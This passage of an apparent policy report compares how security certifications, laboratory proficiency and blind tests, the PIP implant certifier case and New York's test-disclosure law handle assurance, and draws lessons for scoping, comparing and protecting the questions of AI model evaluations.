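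Both schemes let vendors get approval for limited changes without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates to Common Criteria certificates, all for products in which a vulnerability had been found. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product received its certificate. In another, the vendor revised the instructions to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

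Chips are even harder to fix. Owners can't update the software on older YubiKeys, so those keys will remain vulnerable to EUCLEAK. Roche still advises owners to keep using them, because an attacker needs the device itself and expensive equipment, and the keys protect against much more common attacks. The German authorities later certified corrected versions of three Infineon products, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported, and left manufacturers to inform their own customers.

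That chain of notification can break down. In June 2017 an official memo warned EU governments about the ROCA flaw, but it named products that Estonia didn't use. Estonia's identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software, and its government learned of the danger only in September, shortly before an election in which citizens could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later traced references between certificates, linking the flaw to 16 certified products and finding 119 more that referred to them.

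FIPS 140 has long queues. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) shows that laboratories were testing 233 modules on June 8, 2026, at least one of which had been on the list since August 2024. NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed another 181 in or awaiting government review on November 30, including one that had been waiting for its review to begin since August 2025. Some of this delay is outside the reviewers' control. About three in ten of the modules on that list were waiting for the laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments, and a review can't begin until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee.

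A certificate can also expire because the standard has changed, even if the product hasn't. NIST allowed agencies to use modules certified under FIPS 140-2 in new systems through September 21, 2026, then moved the remaining certificates to a "Historical" list. The modules still work, but Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, explains that agencies should not include them in new purchases. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, adds that certificates under the replacement, FIPS 140-3, last five years. Both write for companies with an interest in selling certified software, but NIST did set the deadline, which helps explain why every module in its queue is awaiting certification under FIPS 140-3.

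The European Union has tried to reduce the problem of ageing certificates. Its new scheme, EUCC, has been replacing the member states' separate Common Criteria schemes since February 2025. Certificates normally last no more than five years. The vendor must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse their effects and report serious ones to the body that issued the certificate, which can suspend or withdraw it. A vendor can also have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. National authorities must check a sample of certified products every year. But EUCC does less about certificates with a narrow scope, because the vendor still writes the Security Target and hires the laboratory.

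### Scope and updates in AI evaluation

An AI developer can narrow an evaluation much as the maker of the network camera did. It might have evaluators test a model without the tools that customers can connect to it, or ask them to assume that nobody will steal the model and strip out its safeguards. The evaluator's conclusion could be accurate but irrelevant to how people will use or misuse the model. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits would have the same weakness as EAL4 if developers could choose the claims.

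A common profile for AI would list the dangers, tools and assumptions that every evaluation has to cover. It would work best if the people who rely on the results controlled the list and developers advised them. It should also leave evaluators time to look for problems that aren't on the list. Researchers whom Infineon hadn't hired found the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws in its products, which they could study freely, and they chose what to look for. Evaluators of unreleased AI models have that freedom only if the developer's contract allows it.

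Updates are a bigger problem for AI than for encryption chips. A vendor that corrects one function of a chip can often show that the others are unchanged, so a laboratory need only test the correction. Further training can change an AI model's behaviour even on tasks unrelated to the update, so an evaluator can't safely assume that old results still hold for behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. A published result should at least identify the exact model, tools and safeguards tested, and the changes that would require a new test.

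Requiring a new evaluation before every change would repeat the worst feature of the security schemes, because a developer that discovered a way around its safeguards could not fix it until the evaluation was finished. It would be safer to let developers make urgent fixes at once and have an evaluator check them soon afterwards.

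## How testing laboratories are checked: accreditation and proficiency tests

Laboratories that test products for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 need accreditation before they start work, and so do many laboratories that analyse blood, paint or bullets. But accreditation assessors see only a small part of a laboratory's work, so laboratories also have to take proficiency tests, in which they measure samples whose correct results someone else knows.

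### The chain of accreditation

Most accredited testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers staff training, instruments, methods and records. One of them is the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited the centre (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Assessors from such a body visit the laboratory, watch people work and read the records. Accreditation covers only particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in blood may not be accredited to measure arsenic.

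Accreditation bodies check each other under an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up in 2000. A team from several of these bodies examines each member about every four years. Members then accept one another's accreditations, so a buyer in Japan can rely on a test report from Brazil.

| Under review | Reviewer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A product or sample | The laboratory | The customer, often the manufacturer |
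| The laboratory | An accreditation body | The laboratory |
| The accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies | The accreditation bodies, largely out of laboratories' fees |

The party under review usually pays for the review, and ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't forbid that. It requires a laboratory to keep commercial and financial pressure from affecting its results, to keep looking for risks to its impartiality, and to show how it removes or reduces them. A separate standard bars accreditation bodies from selling advice or doing the kind of testing they accredit.

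These rules leave laboratories some room to shop for a lenient accreditation body. Several bodies compete for laboratories in the United States, while EU law gives each member state a single non-profit one. Reviewers from one body may also be lenient with another that will later review them, much as governments in the Common Criteria scheme avoid criticising their allies' laboratories. But a lax member makes every member's accreditations less valuable, so the others have a reason to be strict.

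### How a proficiency test works

In a proficiency test, an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and turns each result into a z-score:

z = (x − assigned value)/σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, the assigned value is the organizer's best estimate of the right answer, and σ is the standard deviation the organizer allows for ordinary error. A z-score of up to 2 in either direction is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 is questionable, and one of 3 or more requires action.

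Suppose an AI evaluator reports that a model answered 61% of a benchmark's questions correctly. If the assigned value is 55% and σ is 2 percentage points, then z = (61 − 55)/2 = 3, and the evaluator has to find out what went wrong.

If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a competent laboratory will score beyond 2 in either direction about once in 22 tries and beyond 3 about once in 370. With 20 competent laboratories in a round, there is roughly a 60% chance that at least one will look questionable, so a single score of 2.5 is only a warning.

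The result depends heavily on how the organizer sets σ. If σ is 4 points instead of 2, the evaluator's z-score falls to 1.5, which is satisfactory. An organizer that sets σ from the spread of the laboratories' results will be most lenient when the laboratories as a group perform poorly.

The assigned value, against which laboratories' results are judged, can also be wrong. New York State's programme for metals in blood and urine has set it using measurements from selected reference laboratories and statistics that limit the influence of extreme results. *Proficiency Testing for Trace Elements in Clinical Matrices* reports that the organizers tested the programme by circulating lead-containing goat's blood that NIST had prepared as a reference material but not yet released.

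Some programmes use fixed limits instead of z-scores. In a 2012 round for arsenic in blood, the Wadsworth Center (2012), New York's public health laboratory, accepted results within 6 micrograms per litre or 20% of the target, whichever was greater. Of the results from 20 laboratories, 92% were acceptable, but two laboratories got at least two of their five samples wrong. In the Wadsworth Center's programme for identifying fungi, a laboratory that scored below 80% in two of three consecutive rounds might have to stop testing (*Critique January 2011*, 2011).

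### What blind samples reveal

With so much at stake, laboratories have a reason to take unusual care over a sample they recognise as a proficiency test. According to MediaLab, a company that trains laboratory staff, American rules require clinical laboratories to run these samples alongside patients' samples and the same number of times. But an inspector can't easily tell whether laboratories comply.

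*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes the problem of laboratories improving their scores by measuring the test sample several times and reporting the average. Suppose a laboratory measures its patients' samples only once, with a random error 1.5 times as large as σ. It will get a satisfactory score 82% of the time if it also measures the test sample once, and 99% of the time if it averages four measurements.

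Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, measured how much laboratories' results differ when they know they are being tested. They sent the same samples, containing known amounts of lead, to up to 42 certified laboratories both openly as tests and disguised as ordinary patients' blood. The laboratories got unacceptable results 4.5% of the time when they knew they were being tested and 17.7% of the time when they didn't.

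In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues thought most of the differences were too small to matter to patients. But seven laboratories passed the open test and scored below the 80% pass mark on the disguised samples, and two of those had gross discrepancies. A regulator relying on the open test would have had no reason to investigate any of the seven.

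EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a blind test of accredited laboratories using paint chips and dust wipes. Twelve of the laboratories' regular clients submitted the test samples along with their own. Every laboratory had recently passed a proficiency test that it knew about, with samples from the same batches, yet about 11% of the blind results fell outside that test's limits. Some of the most extreme values were reporting mistakes, but a client would still have acted on them.

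Easier samples, as well as special care, could explain such gaps. Reilly and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, also found more errors in covert tests for several common fungi, but noted that the open tests used ideal specimens grown in the best conditions. Easier samples wouldn't explain the gaps in the two lead studies, where the open and disguised samples came from the same source.

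Houston's forensic laboratory routinely tests its analysts with blind samples. Since 2015 its quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, has submitted invented cases through the police property room. A fake drink-driving case has a made-up suspect and vials of blood with a known alcohol content. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers had their own prints entered in the local database under aliases. By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 samples and the laboratory had completed 901, and analysts had recognised only 51 as tests.

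The centre counted all 901 results as satisfactory, but it can accept "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 invented cases in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs that came from the same gun and 74% of the pairs that didn't, and the centre accepted those answers.

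Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so "inconclusive" was often reasonable. But an examiner who gave that answer every time would make no false matches either. The managers of the firearms section also prepared the evidence and reviewed the results, so the check was weaker than the one outside colleges provided in Gujarat.

### The certifier that missed PIP's fraud

Blind samples work as a check when the rater measures something. A certifier that audits a factory can fail without making any measurement errors, because it sees only what the manufacturer shows it.

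European law required the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have its quality system audited by a notified body, a private certifier that a government has approved and supervises. PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland. From about the end of 2002 until 2010, PIP filled implants with an unauthorised silicone gel, which it hid during the auditors' yearly visits.

PIP's purchasing records showed that it had bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making, and none in 2004. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that the auditors had access to these records. It also faulted TÜV's French subsidiary, whose auditors played down the problems they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP.

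Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should pay damages. The EU's highest court held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must do whatever is necessary once there is evidence that a device may break the rules. The court left liability to national law.

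German courts then dismissed claims against the certifier. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 such decisions, the last of which became final that year.

In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, but a higher court overturned that ruling, and in 2021 the Aix court did find fault. It reasoned that an auditor who compared gel purchases with implant production would have seen the mismatch, and that surprise visits would then have exposed the fraud. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that 13,456 women were to receive a provisional €3,000 each, about €40 million in total.

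In May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned several appeal rulings in whole or in part, partly because the judges had been inconsistent about when TÜV's failures began. In one case the court noted that an audit in November 2004 should have caught the mismatch. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says the cases went back to an appeal court in Lyon and stresses that the criminal courts had treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites further French rulings from 2024 under which the certifier can be held liable.

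More than a decade after the fraud came to light, the penalty for missing it was still uncertain, and in Germany there was none. A penalty that slow and unpredictable gives certifiers little extra reason to inspect more carefully. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices changed the inspections themselves, requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices.

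### When several teams run the same AI test

AI evaluators have no proficiency tests of this kind, but government institutes have compared their work. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the scores:

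| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first attempt | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths problems, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three teams had shown the model eight worked maths problems and asked it to reason step by step. They found the cause of the gap only by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. Their software had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text, and had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's first score showed the model making more than two and a half times as many mistakes as the corrected score did.

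If the assigned value is the average of the British and American scores, 95.6%, and the standard deviation is set at 1 point, Singapore's first result has a z-score of −5.7 and its corrected result has a z-score of 0.6. A proficiency test would therefore have flagged the problem at once.

The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team asked the model to reason first and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, because each team tested the model under different conditions.

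The network ran two more exercises in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes one on whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the other, which tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. The teams worked together because they were trying to align their methods. Laboratories in a proficiency test, by contrast, may not compare results before reporting them, because the organizer then couldn't tell which laboratories would have made errors on their own.

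UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network, by then renamed, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Under this guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, evaluators should record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact code, the prompts, the settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. The host matters because the same model's abilities can differ materially from one hosting company to another. Evaluators should also keep full logs, and should adjust their methods on one set of questions and report scores from another.

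Following this advice would have made Singapore's error much easier to trace. But the document covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of the issues specific to testing agents, and how to interpret results. Together, these are much of what readers want to know about a dangerous model.

One of its suggestions could also make evaluators less independent. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigating large differences, to catch a badly hosted model. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but an evaluator that looks for them only when it disagrees with the developer will correct errors that move its scores away from the developer's and miss those that move them closer. Its scores will therefore drift towards the developer's.

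### What a proficiency round for AI would need

As with back-checks, every evaluator in a round would have to test the same version of a model. An organizer could use a saved copy of a model with downloadable weights and specify how to run it, or put a frozen version on one host.

The evaluators would also need shared settings, including the prompts, the answer length limit, the tools, the number of attempts and the grading method. The November 2024 exercise showed that small omissions from such a list can change a score by several points.

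The agreed reference value is harder to establish. A reasonable consensus can come from twenty blood laboratories but not from three AI institutes, particularly if the institutes all use the same software with the same bug. A few reference teams could instead run the test many times with separately written code and resolve any differences between their results before the round begins. On 500 questions with a true score of 55%, chance can give a single run a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points, more than the σ of 2 in the earlier example. Averaging 14 runs reduces it to at most 0.6.

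A round like this would show whether an evaluator can follow instructions. Evaluators of dangerous abilities also need skill at getting a model to do its best, which fixed prompts would not test. The organizer could instead let each team choose its own methods and use the highest score that others can reproduce as the reference value. A team that scored far below it would probably miss dangerous abilities in real evaluations too.

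An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators could use proficiency tests, but a good result would be evidence of competence but not independence. An evaluator has no client to please in a proficiency test, so one that biases its usual reports in developers' favor could still get a perfect score.

Blind tests would help with that, though they would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators than in Houston, where a few invented cases go unnoticed among the many real ones. An evaluator that tests a handful of models a year would probably notice a fake client. Instead, a real developer could take an older model whose abilities several teams had already measured and include it, under a code name, among the versions it sends for testing. If the developer also let the evaluator believe it wanted a low score on dangerous abilities, the result would show whether the evaluator reports what it finds when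 a client would prefer a different result.

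## Secret questions and disclosure laws in standardized testing

Like a blind sample that a laboratory recognises, an exam question stops working once candidates have seen it. Publishers of admission tests therefore keep their questions secret, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are any good. In 1979 New York State passed a law that made publishers release them, and the publishers fought it for years. AI evaluators now face the same conflict with benchmarks, the sets of questions they use to measure what models can do.

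### Why publishers use a question twice

Good test questions are expensive to write, so publishers like to reuse them. Up to half of the questions on the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) appeared in more than one version of the test, according to *Ass’n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of a 1983 court case. The owner of a coaching company had taken the test eight times, and the association that runs it traced 879 questions in his practice materials to the MCAT.

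Reuse also lets publishers compare candidates who took different versions of a test, called forms. Putting scores from different forms on one scale is called equating. Suppose the spring and autumn forms of a test each have 60 questions, 20 of which are the same:

| Average number correct | 20 shared questions | 40 other questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring candidates | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Autumn candidates | 12 | 22 | 34 |

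The autumn candidates scored 8 points lower because they knew less, their form was harder, or both. Both groups answered the same 20 shared questions, so the drop from 14 to 12 on those must come from the candidates. A group that gets 2 fewer right out of 20 should get about 4 fewer right out of 40, or 24 instead of 28. The autumn group got 22, so its other 40 questions were about 2 points harder. The publisher adds 2 points to every autumn score and leaves the remaining 6-point difference, because it reflects what the candidates knew. Publishers use more elaborate statistics, but the reasoning is the same.

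A leak makes this calculation wrong for everyone. If some autumn candidates have seen the shared questions and the group's average on them rises to 14, the group looks as able as the spring one. The publisher will then attribute the whole drop from 28 to 22 to harder questions and add 6 points instead of 2. Candidates who never saw a leaked question get 4 points too many, and the scores of those who saw one are inflated even more.

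### How often a question appears

A publisher that gives a test by computer all year can't write a new version every day, so the computer draws each candidate's questions from a pool. A question's exposure is the share of candidates who see it. Average exposure is the number of questions on the test divided by the number in the pool, so if each candidate answers 30 questions from a pool of 600, the average is 5%.

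Adaptive tests use some questions far more often than others. The computer gives harder questions to candidates who are doing well and easier ones to those who aren't. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, explains that the program selects the question that will reveal most about the candidate's level, so it keeps choosing the same highly informative ones.

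Suppose 60 favourites each reach 30% of candidates and the other 540 questions each reach about 2%. The average is still 5%, but two candidates will typically share about 6 of their 30 questions, compared with one or two if the program used the pool evenly. Now suppose 20 people take the test and each remembers half of it. If the program used the pool evenly, they would collect about 240 questions, covering 40% of the next candidate's test. With the favourites, they would collect only about 170 questions, but these would cover two thirds of the next candidate's test.

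Publishers can cap a question's exposure by randomly withholding it some of the times the program selects it. If the program would choose a question for 40% of candidates and the publisher wants a limit of 20%, the program shows the question only about half the times it is selected and otherwise uses another one. This makes the test slightly less precise, because the replacement is usually a worse question for that candidate.

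An overall cap on how often a question is used can also miss overuse among candidates of similar ability. Kelly cites a simulation in which a very hard question reached 20% of all candidates but nearly 100% of the strongest ones, so a strong candidate could have helped another a great deal. Later methods set a separate limit for each level of ability. By 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) was using one of these methods for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which applicants to American graduate schools take.

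### Kaplan's staff take the GRE

ETS had learned from experience about the risk of exposing test questions. It launched an adaptive GRE in November 1993 and used one pool of questions until the end of September 1994, then replaced it with a second. In May 1994, it assured New York legislators that the GRE used "many pools of questions simultaneously." Motz (1997), the federal judge in a later lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, called this assurance ill-founded. *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group critical of standardized tests, quotes two ETS test developers who had warned a year before the launch that groups of candidates might memorize parts of the pool and combine them.

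In the second half of 1994, Kaplan, the largest test-preparation company in the world, sent 22 employees to take the test, 18 of them after ETS had switched to the second pool. They came back with a list of about 200 questions, or roughly 11 new ones each. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported Kaplan's estimate that this was 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, which would mean the pool held fewer than 300.

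Kaplan gave ETS the list in December. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, allegedly replied that the questions were old, so Kaplan sent two more employees, who saw the same questions. ETS suspended the computerized GRE for the last week of December and offered it during fewer weeks until the following August. It began rotating several pools of questions and sped up work on new ones. It also studied how much candidates' tests overlapped, how much knowing questions in advance raised scores, and how to detect suspicious patterns of answers. Cole later testified that one or two good memorizers could have given the next candidate a substantial advantage.

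Kaplan may have had reasons to embarrass ETS. Motz wrote that a jury could find that Kaplan wanted to delay computerized testing while it developed a better course for the new GRE, and Cole told the Los Angeles Times that computerized tests would make coaching less profitable. Kaplan hired a public relations firm, wrote to the deans of more than 80 universities and told reporters that it had done nothing an ordinary student couldn't do.

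ETS sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Motz wrote that no reasonable person would have faulted Kaplan for simply reporting the problem to ETS, but that a jury could find its publicity campaign unfair. The companies settled in January 1998. Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again. Kaplan had a conflict of interest, but it was right about the flaw. An outsider would have found it very hard to disprove ETS's claim about its many pools without taking the test and remembering the questions.

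Rotating the pools made memorizing harder but didn't end it. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* describes a later case in which websites based in China and Korea published GRE questions. ETS compared scores in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. It suspended the computerized test in those places, but universities had already received the inflated scores.

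### New York's disclosure law

New York's "truth-in-testing" law required test publishers to file with the state, within 30 days of releasing scores, every question that counted towards them, the correct answers, and the rules for converting the number of correct answers into a reported score. Candidates could also get the questions, their own answers and the correct ones for a small fee. Publishers also had to file their research on the test, and anyone could ask to see what they had filed.

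Supporters of disclosure laws wanted candidates to be able to challenge bad or biased questions and learn from their mistakes. They also wanted to help students who couldn't afford coaching, since coaching companies already had ways of finding out what was on the tests.

Publishers objected that they could not reuse released questions, so they would have to write a costly new test each time and might eventually run out of good questions. ETS at first hinted that it would stop offering its tests in New York, according to *Testing the Test*, a Harvard Crimson editorial that supported the law. The objection about equating was weaker, because publishers could put the shared questions in an unscored section, which the law let them keep secret.

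ETS and the College Board, which sponsors the SAT admission test, lobbied against the law, but after it passed, they adopted a similar policy nationwide.

### What disclosure found

The most famous mistake was in the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, which 830,000 students took in October 1980. One question asked how many faces a solid would have if two pyramids were joined along matching triangles. ETS had counted the faces of both pyramids, left out the two that were joined, and got seven. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, saw that in two places a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as a face of the other, so each pair forms a single face and the right answer is five.

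ETS raised almost 250,000 scores by between one and ten points, which cost $110,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported that a Harvard graduate student then found a third answer, eight, by putting one pyramid inside the other. ETS agreed that this was also correct but refused to change the scores again, saying it had not written the test for mathematicians.

Statistics wouldn't have caught the mistake. *Pyramid Power*, an ETS study (Wainer, 1981), analysed the answers of almost all the candidates and found no sign that the answer key was wrong. A common check is whether people who do well on the rest of the test tend to choose the official answer. A question will pass this check if most good students make the same mistake as the question's author.

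In 1982, three New York high-school students separately proved that none of the answer choices for an SAT mathematics question was correct. The College Board rescored 300,000 tests, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982).

Such discoveries were rare, though. Walsh (1990) reports two counts in *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules*. The president of ETS knew of four errors on the SAT and PSAT between 1980 and 1985, two of which required rescoring. FairTest counted about a dozen successful challenges to ETS tests of all kinds since the law passed, four of which led to rescoring. Both counts could be right, since they cover different tests and periods.

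Holland, Lockheed and Nemceff (1982), in *Student Characteristics and the Use of the SAT Test Disclosure Materials*, found that only 4.77% of New York candidates asked to see their tests in the spring of 1980, and that those who did tended to be stronger students from wealthier and more educated families. This weakens the argument that disclosure helps disadvantaged students prepare. But a single student who checks a test can find a mistake, and correcting it helps everyone who lost points because of it.

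Studying an old test didn't raise a candidate's next score much either. Stricker (1982), in *Test Disclosure and Retest Performance on the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, chose students at random to receive the test they had taken in May, along with its answers. When they retook the SAT in October, they scored no better than students who had received nothing. Stricker, like Holland and colleagues, published through ETS, which opposed the law. But the result also undercuts the fear that disclosure would inflate scores, at least when the next test has new questions.

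### What disclosure cost

By 1990, replacing a released SAT form cost more than $300,000, according to the College Board. The College Board offered the SAT four times a year in New York and six times elsewhere, and said a special test for Spanish-speaking students was too expensive to offer in New York. *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) also quotes a campaigner who accused the publishers of cutting test dates to punish the state.

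Replacing a form costs about $1 per student when 300,000 students take it, as in May 1982. The College Board could probably have afforded two more test dates, so the campaigner's argument was reasonable. But when only 5,000 people take a test, the same replacement costs $60 per person, and disclosure could easily make the test too expensive to offer.

### The copyright cases

The Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the MCAT, sued New York in 1979. A temporary order soon excused it from complying, and in January 1990 federal judge Neal McCurn ruled that the disclosure requirement conflicted with the association's copyright.

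The following year, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that ruling in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991) because experts disagreed about whether publishers could reuse released questions. Walter Haney, the state's expert, thought publishers might be able to reuse them once enough were public. He expected candidates to find that learning the subject helped more than memorizing a growing stock of old questions. For example, if a publisher drew its next test from 10,000 released questions, a candidate who had memorized 200 of them would recognize only about 2% of the test.

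The College Board, ETS and other test sponsors had brought their own case in 1990. When it came before McCurn again, Haney conceded that nobody should reuse released questions on an important exam without more research. In *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki*, McCurn (1995) concluded that releasing a question destroyed most, if not all, of its value to its publisher. But he thought the law served the public, so he refused to suspend it completely.

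McCurn's temporary order required the College Board to release up to four SAT forms a year. It could then offer more dates without releasing those forms, provided it warned candidates when they registered. The publishers and the state had used similar arrangements since 1990, and the legislature soon wrote one into the law. New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* sets out the present rules:

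| Test | What the publisher must release |
|---|---|
| SAT or ACT, seven or more regular dates a year | Four forms |
| SAT or ACT, four to six regular dates | Three forms |
| SAT or ACT, three or fewer regular dates | One form for each date |
| MCAT | One form every four years |

The law also required publishers of computerized tests to file the whole pool of questions in use on December 1, 1994. For the GRE, this was the pool that Kaplan's staff had memorized. For the next three years, publishers had to release only part of a pool, equal to one paper form at first and six by the end.

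This compromise lets outsiders judge the quality of a publisher's work from a sample of test forms while the other forms stay usable. But publishers must announce before the testing year which dates they will disclose, so they can take extra care over those forms, as laboratories do with a proficiency test they recognise. Choosing the forms at random after the tests would make the sample more representative, but candidates would no longer know in advance whether they could see their answers.

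### Public AI benchmarks

Anyone can download a public benchmark, check its answers for mistakes and rerun it. But developers train their models on large amounts of internet text, which can include the benchmark's questions and discussions of the answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. Haney's argument about candidates doesn't carry over to AI models, because a model might memorize a large stock of questions with little effort.

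Suppose a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them before, but has memorized the answers to a quarter of the benchmark. It will get all of that quarter right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 70%. An evaluator can detect this by writing new questions of the same kind. If the model scores 60% on those, the estimated share it has memorized is (70 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 25%. With 500 questions in each set, a 10-point gap is unlikely to be luck.

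The new questions might just be harder, though, which is the problem that equating solves. The evaluator can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the benchmark was published. If the older model does equally well on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the newer model's drop. If it scores 45% on the public questions and 40% on the new ones, part of the newer model's drop probably comes from harder questions. This comparison is imperfect because different questions may be hard for different models, but it is much better than looking at the newer model's scores alone.

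### Held-out questions

Evaluators can avoid most contamination by keeping some questions secret from developers, as a held-out set. But testing a model can itself reveal the questions. GRE candidates had to memorize questions to reveal them, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can save every question the evaluator sends and have the whole set after one full test.

The evaluator could reduce this exposure by drawing 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000 for each test. The developer would have seen about 41% of the pool after five tests and 65% after ten. But scores would be noisier, with a standard deviation of up to 5 points on 100 questions, compared with 1.6 on 1,000. The evaluator could also run the model on its own machines, if the developer allows it, or make the developer promise not to keep the questions, though that promise would be hard to verify.

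Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the questions. The holder could show them to a favoured developer, or drop the ones on which that developer's model did badly. Readers couldn't detect either and would be relying on the holder's word, as New York's legislators relied on ETS's. One partial remedy is to publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the question file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. When the holder later releases the questions, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that they are the original ones, but it can't reveal a leak or a badly written question.

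Some version of New York's compromise would help more. For example, the holder could retire a random 200 of its 1,000 questions each year, publish them with the answers and write 200 new ones. If readers found 10 wrong answers among the 200, about 5% of the other 800 would probably be wrong too, with a plausible range of 2% to 8%. A model that scored 99% on the secret questions would then look suspicious, because its answers would match wrong ones in the answer key. That wouldn't prove a leak, since the pyramid question showed that good solvers can make the same mistake as the author.

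The 800 remaining questions would link one year's scores to the next, as the shared questions do in an admission test. But a question would stay secret for five years on average, a long time when a leading model may be out of date within months. Replacing questions faster would reduce the risk of leaks but cost more and leave fewer questions to link the scores. At $500 a question, for example, replacing 200 a year would cost $100,000 and replacing 800 would cost $400,000.

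Releasing old questions should hurt AI evaluators less than it hurt the College Board. An SAT question stays about as hard from one year's students to the next, so a publisher that releases it loses a question it could have reused for years. AI models improve so quickly that many benchmark questions become too easy to be useful even if they stay secret.

Evaluators can't safely publish some questions even then, such as those about making biological weapons, but they could let independent experts inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. They could also borrow a rule from New York's law, which requires publishers to keep a file of challenges to their questions and their replies, and to give copies to anyone who asks. An evaluator could remove the dangerous details from its file and still show how many questions the experts challenged, how many it corrected and how much the corrections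 changed each model's score.

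## Professional standards and published reviews of tests

A test with a correct answer key can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. Releasing old questions, as New York's law requires, does little to prevent this. Professional associations address the problem by writing standards for the whole industry, and independent experts do so by publishing reviews of individual tests. No American agency has to approve a test before a publisher sells it.

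### What the Standards require

The main guide is *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), which people in the field call the Standards. Its sponsors are three American associations, for education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and specialists in educational measurement (NCME).

The most important idea in the Standards is validity, which means how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Under this definition, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. Shepard (2016) defends this as a consensus definition that emerged from a century of disagreement. Critics object that it mixes up what a score means with whether anyone should use the score.

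A girl who has just moved from Brazil might know algebra well but read English slowly. On a mathematics test made up of long word problems in English, she might score 80 on a scale where 100 is average, then 81 on another version a week later. The test would be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, but a school would be making a mistake if it decided she was bad at algebra and put her in a remedial class. The same score might correctly predict that she will struggle for a while in an algebra class taught in English.

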